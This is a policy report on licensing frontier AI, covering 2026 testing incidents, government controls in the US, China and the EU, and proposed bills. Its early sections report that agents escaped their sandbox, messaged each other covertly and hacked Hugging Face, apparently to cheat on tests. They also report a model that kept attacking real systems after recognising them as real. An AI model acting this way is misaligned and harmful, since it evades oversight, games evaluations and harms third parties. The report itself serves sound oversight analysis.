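Most of this evidence supports control of release, because the obvious danger is that a criminal gets access to the model and uses it to attack a hospital. But OpenAI also lists the danger that a model might attack systems nobody told it to attack, and accepts that this could happen during development.

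### Break-ins during testing

This had already happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. The tests used agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to message each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

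*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents that sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators think the main aim was to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could cheat. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The report attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

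The trouble began two months before the attack, during training.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage that agents caused, but their managers do not realise that agents have been communicating |
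| 8 July | Hacking tests are running again, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, or about one in 23,500, a model had gained unauthorised access to real computers. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. In the most serious case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that a model had put online ran on 15 real systems.

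The cause at Anthropic was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, however, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but continued the attack. A newer research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real.

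### Why a licence for release would have missed them

OpenAI had no plan to offer the research model to anyone else, so it would never have applied for a release licence. Anthropic's tests included models built for customers, but no customer was involved in the break-ins. Release licences for those models would not have covered what happened in a test.

Released models also had better protection than the ones under test. OpenAI found that using the software and instructions from its public ChatGPT service could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's products would have detected the attack. OpenAI had left these protections out of the tests to measure what the models could do without them. A licensing authority would want the same measurements before it approved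 a release. Requiring a release licence could therefore lead to more of the testing that caused these break-ins, unless the authority also set rules for how to run the tests.

A licence covering training and internal use would have applied in both cases, but it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had checked its closed test environment, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. An official reviewing the plan in April might well have approved it.

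Continuing duties would probably have helped more. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff first noticed a warning sign more than six weeks before the attack. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access promptly, as Alder must report missing plutonium within an hour, a regulator could have ordered it in June to stop testing.

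The incidents are strong evidence for regulating internal use but weaker evidence for licensing it, because monitoring and reporting duties do not require a licence. The best argument for a licence is that a regulator could easily enforce these duties by suspending the licence of a company that ignored them.

### Can AI help amateurs make a virus?

A common fear is that AI could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to learn the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

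The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

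This result is less reassuring than it looks because so few people in either group succeeded. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not make novices many times more capable, but it can't rule out a smaller benefit that would still matter. It also excluded some of the hardest parts of the job, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

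Models have improved since, and the people most likely to succeed with a weapon are not novices. In *Claude Fable 5*, its June 2026 safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats its models as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with designing new ones. It admits that the judgement about new weapons was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In July, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 below the threshold for designing new weapons.

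The trial and Anthropic's reports are compatible, because the trial measured amateurs and the reports concern skilled teams. But outsiders can check the trial more easily. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes that Anthropic's conclusion depends on tests that take a lot of human work. An authority could not quickly repeat such tests for every application. It could run simple quizzes with less work, but it would learn much less from them. AISI finds that models far outscore people with doctorates on biology questions, but warns that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in the laboratory as an expert.

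For biology, the evidence supports controlling who gets the model and with what safeguards. The case for control is strongest where weights could be published or stolen, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. The evidence gives little reason to stop a company from training a model that it can keep secure.

### What sceptics make of the record

None of these incidents came close to catastrophe. The known victims were a few organisations, and the companies responsible could afford to pay for the damage, so ordinary lawsuits were well suited to dealing with them. The case for prior permission depends on what a more capable model might do in the same situation. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler is more cautious, arguing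 in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, though they do make the risk more than hypothetical.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a disaster were 2% a year, 49 years out of 50 would pass without one. Models as capable as Mythos Preview have existed for only a short time, so a legislator cannot tell from their record whether the risk is above or below 2%.

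Sceptics can also blame the incidents on badly run tests. Anthropic thinks its three cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. OpenAI's test was flawed too, because some of its tasks may have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Better tests would probably have prevented some of the trouble. But much of nuclear regulation exists because people make mistakes with dangerous equipment, and the mistakes at OpenAI and Anthropic led to real break-ins.

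The complaint that companies report on themselves applies to some of this evidence more than the rest. Outsiders have not confirmed most of the evidence that Astra is Critical. In the Hugging Face case, however, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and METR's investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning directly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, although the count does not measure how serious they were.

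METR's access had limits, however. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier behaviour in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. METR acknowledges that, while writing and editing, it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, a concern that an inspector with legal powers would not have.

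### Companies that paused on their own

Both companies reacted quickly once they understood what had happened. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. It also temporarily halted training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

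These decisions were expensive, and a regulator could not easily have made them as quickly. If companies reliably stop when they find a serious problem, a licence removes less risk and is harder to justify.

But the pauses came after the harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The public also hears mainly about companies that stopped, because a company that found a similar problem and carried on would have little reason to announce it. The known pauses therefore cannot show how reliable self-regulation is.

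OpenAI's tests suggest that its newer model, Astra, behaves better. After the attack, the company built a test that tempts a model to cheat by attacking the computers around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that these figures describe test conditions, not normal use. It planned to release Astra with monitoring meant to stop unauthorised actions.

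The hold on OpenAI's largest training run is the strongest example of voluntary restraint in this record, because it delayed work on future versions of the company's most capable model. But OpenAI also decided when to end the hold, after putting in place security requirements it had written itself. Under a licence, OpenAI could still have paused as quickly, but it would have needed to convince someone else before resuming.

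## Where do governments already control the release of frontier models?

In 2026 the US government stopped or delayed frontier models from two companies, although Congress had passed no law requiring them to get permission. China makes developers complete a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. The European Union can order a model off the market but does not approve models in advance.

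### Mythos and the testing agreements

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to a small group of partners, through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. When Anthropic wanted to add more companies that spring, the White House refused. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubts that the White House had a legal basis for refusing, but Anthropic complied, so nobody learned what would have happened if it hadn't. He adds that the EU was pressing Anthropic to let important European firms use the model, and that the refusal kept them out. The policy analyst Neil Chilson thought the refusal did little harm in itself but set a worrying precedent, because informal decisions favour companies with good connections.

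At about the same time, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had allowed this since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes mandatory review. CAISI had no legal power to block a launch, whatever the test results.

Jessica Tillipman, quoted by thezvi, pointed out that the government could also get much the same result as a law by making testing a condition of federal contracts. Another commentator replied that Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over contract terms, so the threat of losing federal business does not always work.

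### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a standing programme within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose them.

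Under Section 3(c) of the order, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security notes that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute authorizing it.

The secrecy makes the programme very different from nuclear licensing. Alder, the hypothetical nuclear laboratory, can use a published formula to work out whether its plutonium needs Category I protection, but Larch, the hypothetical AI developer, would have to ask the NSA whether its model was covered. Larch also could not sue if officials kept the model for 45 days, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a biological virus.

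### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos models and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it suspended access for everyone.

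The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other companies' models.

US export law lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Officials regularly send these "is informed" letters to companies that sell chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* finds no precedent for such a letter covering every foreigner in the world.

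Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a Commerce regulation covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees problems with both. The Commerce Department had said in three published opinions that using software over the internet is not an export, and a bill now in Congress would give it the power it claimed in the letter. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, so it is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians.

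Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. Export regulations generally let a company appeal to an under secretary of Commerce, but that under secretary worked for the official who had signed the letter. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from the usual court review, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic chose to negotiate. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the order went beyond the statute.

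On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In the explanation quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not describe any test they had passed. Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments.

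These controls began as an emergency order, because Fable 5 was already on sale when the letter arrived. They then worked as a licence for 18 days, because Anthropic needed the government's permission to restore foreigners' access.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further than OpenAI did by describing the partners as vetted by the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The delay lasted 12 days, and neither side published a standard that the model had to meet.

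Nine days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which companies could use new models early. The story relied on two unnamed sources. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials might choose a model's first users without ruling on its general release. But while only those users have access, the distinction makes little practical difference to the developer.

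The administration reportedly finished the framework required by the June order in early August, but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of those who had read it worked for large companies, and that a coalition from left and right wanted it made public. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether a developer in the programme may share its model with foreign governments, which could affect pre-release testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

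### What the administration offered in the autumn

Since September the administration has mostly relied on company promises and existing law. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI from hacking systems in unintended ways. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they later set themselves. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by the end of January 2027.

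In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* summarises press reports that the force's charter lets it consider a law requiring laboratories to report security breaches to the government. On 4 November the force's vice chair, Emil Michael, promised to set out within a week or two all the laws that already apply to AI laboratories. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports his warning that without such a framework, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could "kill the industry".

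The Justice Department announced its own task force the next day. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its main job as coordinating enforcement. On 3 December the department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge a company's efforts to obey the law. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials want companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. A company that ignores this advice can still launch its model, though it may fare worse if prosecutors investigate it.

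In late November, Tam's *United States*, a summary of the law for AI developers, still described the federal safeguards as voluntary and the bills before Congress as proposals.

### Is "de facto licensing" a fair description?

| Step in 2026 | Power used | Who decided | Standard | Could the developer appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to widen Mythos access | None made public | White House | None published | No formal route |
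| CAISI testing | Agreement | The developer kept the decision to release | No pass mark | Nothing to appeal |
| Order of 2 June | President's authority over agencies | NSA director sets the threshold | Classified hacking tests | The order gives no enforceable rights |
| Export controls of 12 June | Export law | Commerce Secretary | Risk of diversion, with no published test | Within the department, or in court on narrow grounds |
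| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Request | Administration officials | None published | No formal route |
| August framework | Order of 2 June | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown |
| Statements of November and December | Existing law | Prosecutors and courts | Existing law | Yes, in court |

Adam Conner is a vice president of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which makes the programme "voluntary" in name only.

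Developers' compliance does not by itself show that officials forced them to comply. The government's order sets no penalty for staying out, and companies had their own reasons to cooperate. Some had let CAISI test their models long before anyone threatened them, and thezvi thinks laboratories share models with the British institute because they find the tests useful.

Suppose, though, that an official asks Larch to delay its October launch by a month. No statute requires Larch to agree, but its lawyers know that Commerce can force the model off the market within hours by sending a letter. Larch would probably wait, so for Larch the request would work like a licensing decision. OpenAI was in much the same position on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and Altman's reaction suggests that OpenAI would not have chosen the delay.

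Lutnick's letter of 30 June supports Conner's view more directly. In it, Lutnick tied the return of a licence requirement to whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, which cover future models, so the company could hardly treat its cooperation as optional.

Conner's description fits the industry as a whole less well. A licensing requirement applies to everyone who carries on the activity, but the known restrictions affected two developers and the framework excludes open models. The action against Fable 5 also came after its launch, although Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Nobody outside the programme can tell whether a developer may now refuse to take part, because the framework is secret.

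"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair name for what happened to GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's position since June, but too strong a description of American policy in general. These cases are also weak evidence of how a proper licence would perform, since the developers had no published standard to meet and no deadline for a decision. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Conner, who worries about political abuse, wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review.

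### China's assessment before release

China has the clearest requirement for permission before release. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot, the developer must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. This is legally a filing, but developers must complete it before launch, and officials can demand changes first. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so the rule covers far more than frontier models.

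A 2024 technical standard sets out how developers should run the assessment. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. A Chinese developer can therefore check in advance whether it is likely to pass, which Anthropic and OpenAI could not do in June.

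But the tests mostly check for forbidden content, such as attacks on "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) similarly describes Chinese regulation as focused on lawful data, content labels and the protection of minors. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at breaking into hospital networks. China's system shows that a government can administer a permission requirement for hundreds of AI services, but it doesn't show that the requirement prevents catastrophes.

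The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They regulate the data used to train public services, but they don't require permission to start a training run. It is less clear how they apply to a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to run.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's failed bill.

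If Larch planned to sell its model in Europe and knew in February that its training run would pass this limit, it would have two weeks to notify the Commission. It would then have to test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But it could launch in October without waiting for anyone's approval.

The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself. If necessary, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Larch would have a right to be heard and could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

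The European system combines a notification rule with an emergency power. It gives developers published duties and a proper appeal, which the American letter of 12 June did not. But unlike a licence, it lets a model stay on sale while the Commission discovers the problem and acts, which is a serious weakness if the developer has published the weights.

### Training and internal use

None of these governments generally requires permission to train a frontier model or to use one inside the company that built it.

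| Stage | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No permission needed | No permission needed, but rules on data for public services | Notification above the compute threshold |
| Internal use | No general control | Outside the measures | Mostly outside the Act until the model goes on the market |
| Offering access | Voluntary review, plus requests and export letters | Assessment and filing before launch | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw |
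| Publishing weights | Outside the August framework | Unclear if the developer offers no public service | Same powers, but no way to recall copies |

The export controls on Anthropic were a partial exception, because they stopped the company's foreign employees from using its own models. But the controls applied based on nationality, so an American employee could have kept running the same model with no extra safeguards.

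This gap mattered in July. On 8 July, the day Axios reported the clearance of GPT-5.6, OpenAI was running the internal tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A review of a public launch would not have covered those tests. The White House accord contains only a promise about this kind of behaviour. In Europe, Larch would have to keep its model secure and report serious incidents once the model was on sale, but the Act would mostly not apply to a research model that stayed inside the company.

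Dario Amodei has proposed a rule that would limit how developers use their own new models internally. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report on his plan, a developer with a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and an authority could extend the wait considerably. The developer could still sell the model to customers during that time if it met the other rules.

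## What licensing laws have been proposed for frontier AI, and how do they differ?

Congress has never required permission to build or release a frontier model, though its members have discussed the idea since 2023. Of the bills and drafts circulating at the end of 2026, only one would clearly require a licence. Most of the others would let developers go ahead unless the government stopped them.

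### What became of the 2023 proposals

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI models above a certain capability level and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Two years later, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he was again asking for more government oversight. That oversight would not necessarily involve licensing.

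The senators who led the 2023 hearing, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. It proposed that an independent body license companies that built advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The senators never turned this outline into a bill.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. This would amount to a licence only if a bad result could stop the launch. An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*,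 would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposes that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and make sure that developers comply. Licensing is one of the options it considers for ensuring compliance, along with voluntary certification and fines from a supervisor. Legislators have mostly adopted reporting requirements. California, New York and Illinois now have frontier safety laws built around disclosure, and none of them makes developers wait for approval.

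### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced this bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet department, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, the Los Angeles Times reports, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that the department would also license laboratories and authorise advanced development before developers reached that stage. The secretary would decide which systems count as advanced, using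 a threshold that changes with the technology.

The bill would allow licenses for advanced AI but never for superintelligence, just as the Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license plutonium but never a privately owned bomb. The line between advanced AI and superintelligence is harder to draw than the one between plutonium and a bomb because it depends on the law's wording, and published accounts of the bill word it differently.

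In a summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. Some people would say that today's best models already meet the first part. The sponsors' later statement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

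*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives a third version, with criteria such as the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the model down. The models that broke into Hugging Face had the second ability. If any one criterion were enough, the permanent ban would cover models that already exist, and the department could not license them.

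The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, twice the ordinary maximum for holding plutonium without a licence. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. According to The News International, employees could also be barred from the industry for ten years.

For Larch, the hypothetical developer, the pause might matter more than the licence. Larch could not start its March training run until the department existed and had finished its rules, and the sponsors' summary gives no deadline for either. A president who disliked regulation and wanted to protect AI companies would do better to open the department quickly and have it write lenient rules, because neglecting it would prolong the pause.

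Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of the time.

### Licences from outside Congress

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has published a more detailed licensing plan called *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would put an independent commission in charge of licensing and require three licences.

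- A training licence for any model above 10^25 operations. The EU's strictest duties begin at the same figure, but they do not include getting approval. The applicant would submit plans for reducing the risks and for shutting the system down.
- A compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. The owner would have to track its hardware and know its customers.
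- An application licence for companies that build products on a licensed model. They would declare what the product is for, and the commission would automatically approve products much like existing ones.

The second threshold, 10^17 operations per second, is very low. A data centre of that size would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to train a model that required a licence. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach the threshold, so the compute licence would cover many universities and ordinary businesses. The application licence would also cover companies that never train a model.

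Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants an international authority modelled on drug regulation, according to Libnanews's summary of an interview he gave to the British press, published on 3 November 2026. Before selling a model, a company would have to give the authority evidence for weighing the model's expected benefits against its possible harms. This would be a licence for release, with the burden of proof on the developer.

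Hinton's proposal goes further than drug regulation in one respect, because no worldwide body approves drugs. The United States and the European Union decide separately, and one can refuse a drug that the other allows. Libnanews also points out that people use a general-purpose model for very different tasks and can connect it to new tools after release, so an approval would have to specify which uses the authority had examined. Drug regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, but doctors may still prescribe them for others, and it would be even harder to hold chatbot users to a list of approved uses.

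### The FRONTIER Act

Sources give different dates for the FRONTIER Act's introduction. Crowell & Moring puts it in June 2026, but the official announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), is dated 23 July. The bill-tracking site LegiScan gives the same July date in *US HB9925* (2026). The announcement names three Republicans and three Democrats as the original sponsors. The mistaken June date probably comes from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft on 4 June and later split it up, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

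The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places greater duties on larger companies, but it does not require developers to get permission for anything.

| Developer | Size, measured over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the day of launch; report serious safety incidents |
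| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety plan and follow it, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire an independent verifier to assess whether the company controls catastrophic risk well enough |

A company reaches a higher tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would therefore avoid the audit, even if it used a very capable model internally.

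The bill's licence is for the verifiers, who must convince an under secretary of Commerce that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be too risky, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

Verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. This test is close to the break-even rule, and it requires probability estimates of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy. Under this test, a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a substantial risk of catastrophe.

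A verifier cannot block a launch. If it thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may issue an emergency order. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

### How an emergency order would work

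The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment only if there is a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaping human control.

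Suppose the Secretary orders Larch to withdraw its model, and Larch and the Secretary both use all the time the bill allows them.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Larch receives a provisional order and must obey it |
| 10 | Last day for Larch to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule on Larch's objections |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one |
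| 135 | The final order expires unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

The Secretary should normally give Larch a chance to fix the problem before issuing the provisional order, but may skip this step in an emergency. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary also makes the final decision, even if another officer runs the hearing. Except to challenge the law itself as unconstitutional, Larch cannot go to court until the Secretary issues a final order, and the judge can then overturn that order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

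A provisional order could have kept Fable 5 offline without judicial review for the full 18 days that the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic lasted. But Anthropic would have received a description of the danger and a list of conditions for lifting the order, neither of which it got in June. A company that defies an order could have to pay $10 million a day, and people who wilfully defy one face up to ten years in prison.

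The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some informal pressure of the kind officials used in 2026. It might not have ruled out the letter to Anthropic, since Commerce later described its concern as the risk of "diversion" and could argue that this was separate from imminent catastrophic risk.

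It is harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to report a loss of control, and OpenAI's agents were escaping their test environment in May, so regulators might have heard about it weeks before the break-in. It is much less clear that the Secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop, because agents leaving one another messages did not obviously threaten 50 lives or $1 billion of property.

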